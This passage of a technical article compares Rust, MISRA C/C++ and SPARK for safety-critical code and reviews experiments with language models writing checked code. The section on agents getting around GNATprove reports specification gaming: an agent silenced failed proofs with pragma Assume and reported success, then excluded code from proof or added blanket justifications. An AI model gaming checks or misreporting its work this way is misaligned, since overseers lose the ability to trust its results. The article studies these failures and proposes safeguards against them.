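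Much can still go wrong in safe Rust. For example, the obvious midpoint formula from the binary search still overflows for 2,000,000,000 and 2,100,000,000. By default, Rust stops the calculation in test builds but lets the number wrap around in release builds, giving a midpoint of -97,483,648. Unlike in C, this result is defined, but it is still wrong. SAE International's *Safety and Cybersecurity Recommendations for the Use of the Rust Language* (2026) gives guidance on using Rust in critical and safety-related software. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car software, uses these recommendations as the baseline for its *Writing Rust Code incl. Coding Guidelines*, which therefore requires overflow checks in release builds too.

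With the checks on, the overflow causes a panic, which ends the thread or the whole program. A failed array check also causes a panic. Werner and Wübbeke (2026), in slides on MISRA C++, cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a single out-of-bounds access in a Windows driver affected 8.5 million computers. In safe Rust, that access would have caused a panic, but the result might have been much the same, since a panic in a driver can also halt the machine. GNATprove would have required a proof that the index was in bounds. Eclipse S-CORE tells programmers to avoid panics by using functions that return an error value, and to document how the program handles any panic that still occurs.

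The Rust compiler also does not detect logic errors. The wrong `and` in Tokeneer's audit code would have compiled in Rust too. Threads can still deadlock, and execution times and stack use need separate analysis, as they do in C.

### Unsafe code

Some necessary operations are beyond the compiler's ability to check, such as reading a hardware register or calling a C function. Rust permits them only in code marked `unsafe`:

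```rust
// SAFETY: this address is the wheel-speed register, and reading it changes nothing.
let speed = unsafe { core::ptr::read_volatile(0x4000_1000 as *const u16) };
```

The Rust compiler still applies its usual rules inside an `unsafe` block, but it also accepts a few extra operations and relies on the programmer to use them correctly. A mistake there can corrupt memory that safe code uses elsewhere, so the fault may appear far from the block that caused it.

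*Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) found the `unsafe` keyword in fewer than 30% of Rust libraries, but more than half depended on unsafe code, mostly because they called other libraries that contained it. *Understanding Memory and Thread Safety Practices and Issues in Real-World Rust Programs* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined 600 uses of unsafe code and attributed 42% to reusing existing code, such as C libraries, and 22% to making programs faster. Every memory-safety bug it studied in stable versions of Rust involved unsafe code, although many also involved a mistake in safe code.

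Both studies are six years old and cover public software rather than embedded software such as brake controllers. Embedded programs access hardware directly and often call old C code, so they probably need more unsafe blocks. In *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?* (LeVasseur, 2026), an embedded engineer said that the difficulty ends up at the boundary with C and C++.

Eclipse S-CORE requires programmers to keep unsafe blocks small, wrap them in safe functions and explain in a comment the assumptions behind each block. Clippy, Rust's standard static analyser, can report a missing comment but can't check whether a comment is true. Another tool, Miri, detects undefined behaviour while tests run, so it can miss a fault that no test triggers. Reviewers can at least find every unsafe block by searching for the word "unsafe", whereas in C any line that uses a pointer might be dangerous.

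### What certification still lacks

Rust's compiler is further along than the tools and libraries around it. Ferrocene is a version of the compiler for safety-critical work. The testing organisation TÜV SÜD has qualified it up to level D of ISO 26262, the strictest for cars, and up to SIL 3 of the industrial standard IEC 61508. *Ferrocene 26.08.0 now available* (Ana, 2026), the announcement of the October release, also offers support to customers seeking certification at SIL 4 or at level C of the aviation standard, but this support is weaker than a qualification.

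The certified part of Rust's core library reaches only ISO 26262 level B and SIL 2. A team writing a level D brake controller would have to justify the library functions it uses or write its own. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.05.0 now available!* describes a compiler warning for calls to uncertified functions. A programmer can turn off the warning for a function by adding one line, so reviewers should search for that line as well as for `unsafe`. Cargo, Rust's usual build tool, isn't qualified, so Ferrous Systems suggests calling the compiler from a simple script.

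The Ferrocene team and a British signalling company announced in September 2026 that they would develop the first Rust certification package for the railway software standard EN 50716. Jessie (2026), in *Bringing Rust to Safety-Critical Railway Signaling*, says only that an upcoming release should include the package.

A safety assessor also needs a specification that defines what each language feature does. Rust long lacked a suitable one, so industry wrote the Ferrocene Language Specification, which a team within the Rust Project has maintained since 2025. The rules for unsafe code are less complete. The Rust Project's *Safety-Critical Rust*, a list of goals for 2026, reports gaps in the documentation of common patterns, so a reviewer may have no authoritative text for deciding whether an unsafe block that uses one of them is correct.

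Measuring test coverage is another problem. At its strictest level, DO-178C requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself (MC/DC). The Rust Project removed its partial support for measuring MC/DC because nobody had committed to maintaining it. Companies are now working on a replacement. LeVasseur also found no tool that generates Rust from Simulink diagrams, which many control engineers use to design software.

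The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium is meant to close such gaps. The Rust Foundation, AdaCore, the chip designer Arm, a Toyota subsidiary and others founded it in June 2024 (Cox, 2024, *The Rust Foundation Announces Consortium for Safety-Critical Applications*). It considers compliance with ISO 26262 achievable with moderate additional effort, and has not yet published its analyses of IEC 61508 and DO-178C. Its coding guidelines still cover only some of the intended subjects, although it hoped to finish most of the guidelines by the end of 2026. MISRA has not written rules for Rust, but it has published an addendum to MISRA C:2025 that assesses which of its C guidelines apply to Rust. Rozenau regards this as a first step towards Rust rules.

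Teams already ship Rust products at SIL 2 and at level B for cars, so Rust is a practical choice for new code up to those levels. LeVasseur gives the examples of a mobile robot and software that analyses brain signals in intensive care. For a level D car component or the most critical aircraft software, MISRA C++ is easier to justify today because coverage tools, code generators and qualified compilers exist for C++.

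### The four options compared

| Option | Subject of the checks | Who or what checks | Guarantee | Escape hatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISRA C:2025 | Dangerous or confusing constructs in C | Separate analysers and reviewers | Depends on the analyser; none for the whole set of rules | Deviations; advisory guidelines can be disapplied |
| MISRA C++:2023 | The same for C++17 | Separate analysers and reviewers | As for MISRA C | As for MISRA C |
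| Rust | Types, ownership, unset variables; array bounds and optionally overflow | Compiler; run-time checks for bounds and overflow | Memory safety and no data races in safe code, but panics can occur | `unsafe` |
| SPARK | Types, ownership, run-time errors, contracts | Compiler and GNATprove | At Silver, no run-time errors except running out of memory; at Gold, chosen properties too | Justified messages, assumptions, code outside SPARK |

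Rust users who want SPARK's stronger guarantees can try Verus, an open-source tool that proves Rust code correct against its specification. AdaCore announced in November 2026 that it would work with Verus researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (Barker, 2026, *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust*). The announcement does not name a certified product that relies on Verus.

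### Does Rust make MISRA-style rules unnecessary?

Many of the MISRA rules described earlier are largely unnecessary in Rust. An `if` condition must be Boolean, a program cannot read an unset variable, and signed and unsigned numbers do not mix without an explicit conversion. The number `010` means ten. If `x` has 16 bits and `y` has 32, `y = x * x` does not compile. A supplier also can't put off these checks until just before delivery, because code that fails them doesn't run.

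The engineer who built the mobile robot told LeVasseur that the compiler now does roughly 90% of the checking that external tools used to do. This is one person's estimate, from interviews conducted for the Rust Project. In another quotation, an engineer with the same job title applies the 90% figure to "stack analysis", which the compiler hardly does.

However, a Rust programmer can make the same multiplication compile by writing `u32::from(x * x)`, which converts the result after multiplying, too late to prevent an overflow. If `x` is 65,535, the program either panics or sets `y` to 1. MISRA C's Rule 10.8 forbids this mistake. Rust's `as` operator can also discard part of a number without warning, so `300u16 as u8` gives 44. Eclipse S-CORE has a rule against using `as` for conversions.

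That rule is one of more than 60 recommendations in S-CORE's list. As in MISRA's system, each is either required or advisory, and developers are expected to give reasons for departing from a required one. The subjects differ from MISRA C's, since a good part of the list concerns unsafe code, panics and libraries downloaded from the internet. But the rules on stack use and dynamic memory address problems that Rust shares with C. With either Rust or MISRA C, a team must still decide what its brakes should do when a sensor fails.

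Rust therefore replaces most of MISRA's rules on types and undefined behaviour, but a project still needs rules for the rest of what MISRA covers. Few companies will rewrite all their existing software, so most will have to keep applying MISRA rules to the C and C++ code that their Rust programs call. Rust's guarantees don't extend to that code, and Eclipse S-CORE requires programmers to check the values passed between the languages.

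## Getting language models to write MISRA C and SPARK

A team can ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write code in its chosen language subset. By 2026, models were producing SPARK programs of many thousands of lines that GNATprove accepts. Published experiments with MISRA rules are much smaller, and most used models that companies have since replaced.

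### The loop

Most of these experiments use some form of loop. The model writes code from a prompt describing the task, and the code is compiled and checked with either a MISRA analyser or GNATprove. If the checker reports a problem, the model receives the message and changes the code, and this repeats until the checker reports no more problems or the attempts run out. With a chatbot, a person runs the tools and copies the messages into the conversation, while an AI agent runs the tools itself.

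Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gives an example of one round. ChatGPT had written a checksum function, which calculates a short number from a message so that the receiver can detect damage. PC-lint Plus, a commercial analyser, reported the first line below because it does not convert the result of the shift back to 16 bits. Umer gave ChatGPT the line and the rule, and it returned the second:

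```cpp
return static_cast<std::uint16_t>((sum2 << 8U) | sum1);

return static_cast<std::uint16_t>(static_cast<std::uint16_t>(sum2 << 8U) | sum1);
```

Both lines give the same result, because `sum2` never exceeds 254 in this function. The loop removed a harmless violation without doing any damage.

The checks can be stricter for SPARK. In the forum thread *Best LLMs for ADA (SPARK)*, the developer of a benchmark published by AdaCore describes giving the agent a single command to run after every step. The command builds the program, checks for formatting warnings, attempts a proof at the Silver level and runs the tests.

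### Counting MISRA violations

Umer asked five free chatbots for C++ code that implements popular checksums and is "100% compliant" with MISRA C++, then checked the code against the standard's 2008 edition.

| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Did it compile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini | 65 | 32 | Yes |
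| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

The program with the best score does not compile. Only 4 of the 155 violations concern advisory rules, but many of the other 151 are harmless. Two lines of test code account for 16 of ChatGPT's 18 violations. One of these lines, a list of eight test bytes, produced 12 although every value fits its type.

*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026), a report from Middle East Technical University, describes a similar experiment with C and the 2012 edition of MISRA C. Öztop gave six AI tools two tasks, three times each, which produced 36 files, and left test code out of the violation counts. On the first task, a checksum, the tools' averages ranged from 0.3 to 2.3 violations per file, and 16 of the 18 programs worked at the first attempt.

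The second task was an encoder for COBS, a method of rewriting a data packet so that it contains no zero bytes. A zero can then mark the end of the packet. This takes more work with pointers and buffers, and the results were worse:

| Tool | Programs that worked, out of 3 | Advisory violations | Required violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini | 3, one after a correction | 7 | 2 |
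| ChatGPT | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 19 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2 | 27 | 2 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | 38 | 8 |

Claude had the fewest violations and the lowest pass rate, 33%. Öztop suggests that it may prioritize following coding standards over getting the algorithm right, but three programs are weak evidence for this. Also, both of Claude's failures consisted of extra zeros in the output, and the prompt names zero as the delimiter. If the zeros came at the end of the packet, Claude may simply have added the end marker.

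The report is also unclear about which models Öztop tested. It lists "Claude 5.5 Sonnet", although Anthropic's Sonnet model in December 2025 was version 4.5. It names Google's model as Gemini 3 Pro in one place and Gemini 2.0 Flash in another.

Across both tasks, Öztop found 115 advisory violations, 40 required and no mandatory ones. The total of 155 is by coincidence the same as Umer's, but three quarters of these violations are advisory. Nearly half of them, 73, broke Rule 15.5, on having a single exit, and would not count under the current edition because MISRA disapplied that rule in 2025. The three most dangerous violations moved a pointer outside its array. All were in COBS decoders that ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot had added, although the prompt asked only for an encoder.

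The largest of these experiments, *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%*, covered 26 C++ tasks and four models, with 20 runs under each condition. The code initially had 23 to 29 violations of MISRA C++:2023 per thousand lines. The researchers then added short instructions to the prompt, condensed from MISRA's text, on the 3, 5 or 10 rules that each model broke most often. Violations fell by 44% to 83%, and code from GPT-5 and o3 had about four per thousand lines.

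One advisory rule, which discourages standard type names such as `int`, dominated the original violations. Much of the improvement may therefore come from models writing `std::int32_t` instead. But violations of rules the instructions did not mention also fell. The extra instructions significantly reduced the share of programs that passed their tests in two cases, GPT-4.1 with three rules and o3 with ten.

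These rates cannot be compared between studies. Umer's 155 violations in 314 lines amount to 494 per thousand lines, roughly 20 times the rate in the larger experiment without added instructions. The two studies used different editions and tasks, and test code inflated Umer's count, so the models did not necessarily become 20 times better.

### Repairing the violations

Umer also gave each chatbot its own code, named a rule that the code broke, and asked for a repair. The chatbots repaired 42 of 79 violations of three common rules. ChatGPT repaired all 9 of its own, while Meta AI repaired only 4 of its 21 unwanted conversions from signed to unsigned numbers.

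A repair can also satisfy a rule without improving the program. Two of the test programs calculated checksums and never used them, which MISRA forbids. Microsoft Copilot added `(void)xorChecksum;`, the same trick that silences Rule 17.7 in C. Meta AI changed the last line of the main function:

```cpp
return 0;       // before: the program never uses crc8
return crc8;    // after
```

On an ordinary computer, a program returns zero to report success and any other number to report failure, so the repaired program would report failure for nearly every checksum, even a correct one. A useful repair would have compared the checksum with its expected value, which was presumably the point of the test.

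Toyota's software subsidiary has tried the loop on real driver-assistance code. In *Agentic AI for a Zero-Accident Future*, Koide, Mochimaru and Sawai report that a general-purpose model resolved about half of the MISRA violations. They then added a database of past corrections and divided the work among three agents. One proposes a correction, another reviews its readability, and the third checks it against the rules and assigns a confidence score. This system resolved 81.5% of violations. An engineer decides whether to accept each change.

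The company also reports that 97.1% of the generated code was syntactically correct. The other 2.9% poses little danger, because a compiler would reject it. Corrections that compile but change what the program does matter more. Their frequency is p in Hatton's calculation of when MISRA corrections do more harm than good, but Koide and colleagues do not report it.

Such changes do happen, at least with smaller models. In *Open Source LLM Performance in Automating Embedded C Software Quality Improvements*, Struck and Kumaraswamy (2026) had five open-source models rewrite a large C function from a car to follow a set of coding rules. The rewritten code often read variables before setting them, contained placeholders or left out part of the logic. A function with missing logic may well have fewer rule violations than the original.

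### From missing annotations to whole functions in SPARK

In early work on SPARK, the model only had to fill in missing annotations. In *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, Cramer and McIntyre (2025) took 16 programs that people had already written and proved, and removed loop invariants and assertions in various combinations to create 71 cases. Their tool, Marmaragan, prompted GPT-4o to put back whatever the proof needed and ran GNATprove on the answer. It allowed 12 attempts per case, split between fresh answers and retries that included GNATprove's messages.

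GPT-4o solved 36 of the 71 cases (50.7%) in at least one of five runs, each of which split the attempts differently between fresh answers and retries with feedback, but no single run solved more than 26. Retries helped only a little. The run with 12 fresh answers and no feedback solved 20 cases, while the better mixtures solved 24 to 26. GPT-4o solved all seven cases where only an assertion was missing, but only 4 of the 16 where one loop had lost all its annotations. The prompt also didn't forbid `pragma Assume`, which makes the prover accept a condition without proof.

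These results are now mainly of historical interest. The benchmark developer in the August 2026 forum thread writes that the leading models do "fantastically well" on small SPARK problems.

Another forum thread, *Steelman*, shows why the choice of check matters during training too. Steelman is a small model that its developers trained specifically to write Ada. In 2026 they compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 on 19 SPARK challenges:

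| | Steelman | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 11 | 16 |
| Passed the tests | 10 | 12 |
| Proved by GNATprove | 3 | 9 |

Steelman nearly kept up on the tests but fell behind on the proofs. Its developers realised that they had scored its SPARK code only on whether it compiled and had never run GNATprove on it. They are now adding proof to the training.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of proof languages, did not include SPARK. It gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code that a prover would accept. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for proof, 44% in Rust with the Verus tool and 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs.

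In 2026 a long-time Ada programmer proposed a SPARK track for the vericoding benchmark, with 26 tasks translated from its Dafny set, and announced it in *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*. The track's test program rejects any answer that uses `pragma Assume` or `SPARK_Mode => Off`. It also rejects answers for which GNATprove performed no checks, a mistake the programmer had once made.

He ran the tasks on his desktop computer with qwen3-coder, an open model far smaller than the leading ones. With five attempts per task and GNATprove's messages, it solved none of the 26. Every failure came from an array that the program did not initialize, although 22 of the answers contained a sound loop invariant. He then added a short explanation of how to write such code in SPARK and improved it over several rounds, and the model solved 25 tasks. With the finished explanation and one attempt per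 task, it solved 19, so it had mostly lacked knowledge about SPARK that fits into a prompt.

The programmer is cautious about the figure of 25 because four of the tasks closely resembled ones he had used while writing the explanation. Without those four, the scores are 21 and 15 out of 22. One of the two hardest tasks was solved only after somebody had read a correct answer, so he did not count it.

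In September he reported in *A benchmark for SPARK proof work* that some of the translated tasks had defects. Four had contradictory postconditions, so no program could meet them. Another was unprovable because of code the model was not allowed to change. The four impossible tasks presumably come from a larger set than the original 26, since otherwise nobody could have scored 25 honestly. He no longer regards 25 out of 26 as a clean result.

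He also found a reason to distrust comparisons between languages. Eight of nine leading models solved a task about cumulative products in Dafny, and none solved it in Verus. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so the product cannot overflow and there is less to prove. Some of the gap between 82% and 44% may come from such differences rather than from the models' abilities.

### 77,700 lines of security software

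*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports the most substantial experiment. Tobias Philipp works at secunet, a German security company, where he also advised on Marmaragan. His agents wrote and proved a collection of security software in SPARK. It includes encryption algorithms, some designed to withstand quantum computers, and programs for the widely used protocols TLS (web connections), IKEv2 (private networks) and SSH (remote login).

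The agents started from a published standard or a description in plain language. They wrote tests, types and contracts before the code, then ran the tests and GNATprove. They had a "skill", a file of instructions on writing provable SPARK, which they extended after every project with what they had learned. Its instructions for a failed check were to find the cause first and to try narrower types and better contracts before giving the provers more time, which is similar to AdaCore's advice to human programmers. The human supervisor set the general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code, contracts or proofs.

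Philipp first used GPT-5.5 and then switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money. He noticed no change in quality and concluded that GNATprove mattered more than the choice of model. Both models were among the strongest available, so his conclusion may not hold for weaker ones.

| Part | Lines of code | Proof obligations | What GNATprove established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Correctness of the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, AES and the X25519 key exchange; absence of run-time errors for the rest, including all the post-quantum algorithms |
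| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Correctness of the code that reads its input formats; absence of run-time errors in the code that handles signatures |
| TLS and a chat client | 15,000 | 3,496 | Absence of run-time errors |
| IKEv2 | 6,700 | 2,039 | Absence of run-time errors |
| SSH | 3,800 | 1,190 | Absence of run-time errors |
| Hash map (a lookup table) | 1,800 | 5,039 | Correctness |

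GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations. A few were too hard for the automatic provers, so the agents wrote proofs for Isabelle, an interactive prover that checks each step of an argument.

The totals include a hash map that, according to a note in the paper, a person wrote. It contributes a tenth of the obligations. Without it, the agents' share is about 75,900 lines and 44,241 obligations. The protocols and the certificate authority make up 55% of the lines but only 19% of the obligations, and none of the protocol programs has a proof that it follows its protocol. The agents also copied the code for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum algorithm, for each of its variants instead of writing one generic version, which adds lines and obligations without adding functions.

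Philipp reports in the abstract that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less human time than verifying by hand, a range based on FrodoKEM alone. A junior SPARK developer had taken about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable program and prove that it had no run-time errors. The supervisor spent about six hours on the agents' version, which gives a factor of 40. Including the time for review and for building the skill roughly halves that factor. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. An experienced developer might have been much faster than the junior one, and neither version was proved correct, so the savings could be different for such proofs. Still, FrodoKEM, the SSH program and ML-KEM, another post-quantum algorithm, together took only about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees.

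### Faults that survived the proof

Two of these three programs contained serious faults after GNATprove had proved every obligation. In SSH, both sides derive their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them:

```text
Standard:  key = HASH(K, H, X, session_id)
Agent:     key = HASH(K, X, H, session_id)
```

K is the secret the two sides share, H is a hash of their first messages, and X is a letter that distinguishes one key from another. Neither version can cause a run-time error, and no contract specified the order. The connection appeared to start normally because the opening steps depend only on H, but it failed at the first encrypted packet from OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error, so only a test against an independently written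 program could reveal the fault.

The FrodoKEM fault was in the routine that packs a message into a table of numbers. The routine always stored two bits per number, which is correct for the smallest variant, but the larger ones need three or four. The smallest variant passed its official test vectors (inputs with known correct outputs), but those for the larger variants exposed the mistake.

A contract could have caught either fault only if it stated the right order or the right number of bits. The agents wrote both the contracts and the code, so they could have made the same mistake in both. They could also have repeated it in their tests, which Philipp did not audit separately. He relied on official test vectors, other people's programs and human review of the specifications against the standards.

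GNATprove also cannot detect whether a program leaks a secret through its timing, for example by taking longer for some keys than for others, so Philipp added two timing tools to the loop. These tools test for leaks but do not prove that there are none.

In another project, proof exposed faults that the tests missed. AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes an agent that translated part of a drone control system from C++ into about 1,000 lines of SPARK. The tests compared the new program with the old one, so they could not detect a bug that the agent had copied. GNATprove could not prove the translation, partly because the C++ code sometimes calculated an infinite or negative width for the area that a sensor covers.

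### How the agents got around GNATprove

Agents also used SPARK's features for bypassing proof to make failed checks disappear, which is a form of specification gaming. In Philipp's first attempt at ML-KEM, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it added `pragma Assume` to silence them and reported success. After a human reviewer noticed, Philipp changed the skill to forbid this, but the agent then began to exclude code from proof with `SPARK_Mode => Off` in many places.

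The vericoding track can reject both automatically because its tasks are small functions that need neither. Philipp's network programs have to call the operating system through code outside SPARK, so he could not ban `SPARK_Mode => Off` completely. He relies on the wording of the skill and on human review.

The agent in the drone project used a third way to avoid proof, the `pragma Annotate` justification. Tony Aiello, AdaCore's product manager for SPARK, asked it to prove that the translated code had no run-time errors. It proved almost nothing and added justifications throughout the program. Aiello spent a couple of weeks, part-time, finding out why the proof had failed. The agent had nested loops five deep and copied C++ number types with no useful limits on their range. Calculations with fractions and sines were hard for the provers. Some of the code was also wrong, so no valid proof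 was possible. A reviewer who accepted the agent's justifications would probably have accepted those bugs too.

Aiello wrote down what he had learned in a skill file, and the agent used the first draft of that file to complete the same proof by itself. AdaCore reports a similar result for a tool that stores information for AI models. An agent rewrote the tool from Python into SPARK with just over a week of part-time supervision, and proved the absence of run-time errors without any assumptions or justified checks. Both accounts come from the company that sells GNATprove, but they suggest that agents use escape hatches less often when they know how to write provable code.

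### Results from autumn 2026

In October 2026 AdaCore published several proofs of full correctness, SPARK's Platinum level. In one project, AI proved correct two versions of the Burrows-Wheeler transform, which rearranges text to make it easier to compress. In another, AdaCore tested Claude on proofs of Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network.

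AdaCore says that AI wrote and proved the encryption algorithm AES, the hash function SHA-256 and HMAC, which authenticates messages, "with no human guidance". The agent worked from the US National Security Agency's specifications in Cryptol, a language for describing such algorithms exactly. This result is the most relevant to Philipp's failures because the agent did not have to work out the requirements from prose, whereas Philipp's agents did with SSH. If the SSH standard had been written in this form and the contracts had matched it, GNATprove could not have proved the code with the swapped fields. Somebody would still have to check that the contracts match the Cryptol text. Few programs outside cryptography have such a specification, and engineers would first have to write one for a brake controller.

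## Deciding whether to accept AI-written code in a restricted language

Some researchers propose requiring an AI to write in a language that a tool can check and accepting only code that passes, instead of trying to establish whether the AI is trustworthy before using its code. SPARK already makes this possible for fairly large programs, as Philipp's security software shows.

### The case for relying on the check

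*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking one takes little. The recipient doesn't need to know anything about the AI that found the proof, because even a superhuman AI cannot prove a false statement. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to find the algorithms, write the code and prove it, while people keep control of the specification. They also want computer hardware that runs only programs with a proof.

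*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for obtaining guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or at least a limit on the probability of harm. They argue that testing is not enough because testers can miss dangerous behaviour. For example, testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

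Dalrymple and colleagues want the most dangerous AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. But safety standards do not always require proof. CENELEC's rail standard accepts static analysis instead, even at its strictest level, and requires testing either way. The comparison is therefore a good argument for requiring strong evidence, but a weaker one for requiring proof.

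SPARK is closer to proof-carrying code than to the proposal with a world model. A contract can specify that a function never requests more than the maximum brake pressure, but whether that pressure stops the car depends on the tyres and the road. Unlike with proof-carrying code, a customer who doubts GNATprove's results has to run the provers again, which takes hours for Philipp's collection, and has to trust that these large programs have no faults. Isabelle, which his agents used for a few obligations, is closer to proof-carrying code because a small core program checks each step of the proof.

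### Objections to the scope of proof

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) appeared before both proposals but disputes the idea behind them. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" general AI is feasible because any proof would rest on current physics and might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. It also includes the objection that hard guarantees are impossible for systems that adapt and work in unpredictable environments.

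These are serious objections to proofs about the outside world or about the AI itself. They hardly affect a proof that a sorting routine sorts its array, because that proof depends only on the computer and the tools working as specified. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid part of the problem because they don't expect the final programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify.

Writing the specification is a more immediate difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to specify a complex task without a substantial gap between the specification and the intention. Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Tokeneer's developers had to specify much the same thing for a door, and their requirements still let a visitor with an invalid card follow somebody else in.

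### What experience with human engineers predicts

A valid proof is equally good whoever wrote the code. But people often infer more from a clean result than the checker has established. If a human team's code has few MISRA violations, the team probably also designed and tested it with care. Barr used the reverse inference, from many violations to a lack of care, against Toyota. A clean result is much weaker evidence of general care when an AI agent has kept changing its code until the warnings stopped. Human programmers do this too, though an agent can try far more versions in a day. Banks (2025), who chairs the MISRA C Working Group, complains in *MISRA* that some programmers use analysers only to get a clean result, and calls it a myth that code without warnings must be good.

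Human engineers also follow conventions that no checker enforces. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the truck maker Scania. Every 10 milliseconds, each control module reads values from a shared database, does some calculations and writes back the results. Experienced engineers know which functions in other modules they may call. Code from language models had violated such conventions, and neither MISRA C nor function contracts necessarily reveal this, because a function can return the right value and still call one that it shouldn't.

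Amilon and colleagues turned the conventions into 17 rules and wrote a checker for some of them. For example, a module may call only the external functions on its list, and must call them in the right order, such as setting up a sensor before reading it. In preliminary trials, two popular language models then generated code for Scania modules that passed all the checks. A company that wants to use checks to decide whether to accept AI-written code may therefore first have to write down the conventions its engineers take for granted.

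Human labour used to be a large part of the cost of following either subset. Koide and colleagues estimate that correcting even one MISRA violation per 20 lines could cost tens of billions of yen a year. Philipp argues that if proof becomes as cheap as his project suggests, companies will have to justify leaving it out. People would then spend most of their time writing specifications and comparing them with the relevant standards. His project gives little evidence of how long that would take for a brake controller, whose requirements nobody has published as an official standard with test vectors.

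Reviewing exceptions still takes human time. In AdaCore's sample report, programmers justified 19 of 2,025 checks by hand. At that rate, a collection with as many proof obligations as Philipp's would have about 460 justifications. If an engineer spent 15 minutes on each, the review would take 115 hours, whereas Philipp's three supervised programs took 16 hours of supervision altogether. A reviewer with such a backlog will be tempted to approve anything that sounds plausible. MISRA's deviation process relies on a qualified person who understands each exception and takes responsibility for it. Philipp also holds engineers accountable for generated code and expects them to be able to explain it. Some comments in his agents' code did not match the code, which makes it harder to explain.

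Control software suits this kind of checking. Scania's modules contain no recursion or unbounded loops, and engineers can often write the modules' requirements as relations between inputs and outputs. Much of what people ask AI to write has no such specification. Philipp's agents also built the user interface of a chat client, and he points out that no proof obligation can express whether it runs smoothly or looks acceptable. Proving that such a program has no run-time errors is still useful, but it leaves most of the users' requirements unchecked.

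### An acceptance procedure

The procedure below combines precautions based on failures in earlier projects. None of those projects used all seven steps, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work together.

| Step | What the team does | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People own the specification | An engineer approves every requirement and the contracts that express it | A correct proof of the wrong requirement |
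| 2. Contracts are locked | The agent cannot change the files that contain them | Weakened postconditions, or preconditions that move a problem to the caller |
| 3. A script refuses escape hatches | It rejects assumptions, justified messages and code outside SPARK, except in listed files | Unproved code that appears to be proved |
| 4. An empty run counts as a failure | The script requires results for every routine and no unproved checks | A success message from a run that analysed nothing |
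| 5. Tests have an independent source | Somebody other than the agent supplies them | The same misunderstanding in code, contracts and tests |
| 6. Trusted tools are named | The team records the versions and settings of the compiler, GNATprove and the provers | A proof for the wrong processor, or an unnoticed change of tool |
| 7. Exceptions are logged | Each has a reason, an approver and a date | Exceptions that nobody reviews again |

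Ada makes it easy to lock contracts because they normally go in a package's specification file, while the code goes in a separate body. The agent needs permission to edit only the body, including its loop invariants and ghost code, which GNATprove checks. C has no built-in contracts, but Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, can prove functions against contracts written as comments. According to Amilon and colleagues, one of its plugins can read contracts from a separate file. The agent must not be able to edit the acceptance script or tests either.

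Philipp could have used a script for the third step. His non-SPARK code, which obtains random numbers and handles network connections, was in separate packages, so a list of permitted files should have worked.

Independent tests are harder to obtain where no official ones exist. Philipp suggests N-version programming, an older technique in which several teams write the same program separately and compare the results. It used to be too expensive, but agents could make it affordable. Agents that use the same model may misread a sentence in the same way, so tests written by an engineer or comparison with an established program provide better evidence. Running the tests on the compiled program can also catch some compiler faults.

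A team that has only a MISRA checker can follow the same steps, with deviations in place of SPARK's escape hatches. The resulting evidence is much weaker, and MISRA warns that following its compliance procedure does not ensure error-free software.

### One routine from contract to acceptance

Amilon and colleagues use a small function called `update_sat` as an example. It raises or lowers a timer by one and keeps it between two limits. Suppose a brake controller uses a SPARK version, called every 10 milliseconds, to track how long a wheel sensor has been faulty. At 100, the controller stops using the sensor. An engineer writes this contract:

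```ada
subtype Count is Integer range 0 .. 100;

function Update (Faulty : Boolean; Timer : Count) return Count with
  Global => null,
  Post => (if Faulty and Timer < 100 then Update'Result = Timer + 1)
    and (if not Faulty and Timer > 0 then Update'Result = Timer - 1);
```

The line `Global => null` forbids the function to use global variables, so it cannot change the brake pressure as a side effect. The agent first writes:

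```ada
return (if Faulty then Timer + 1 else Timer - 1);
```

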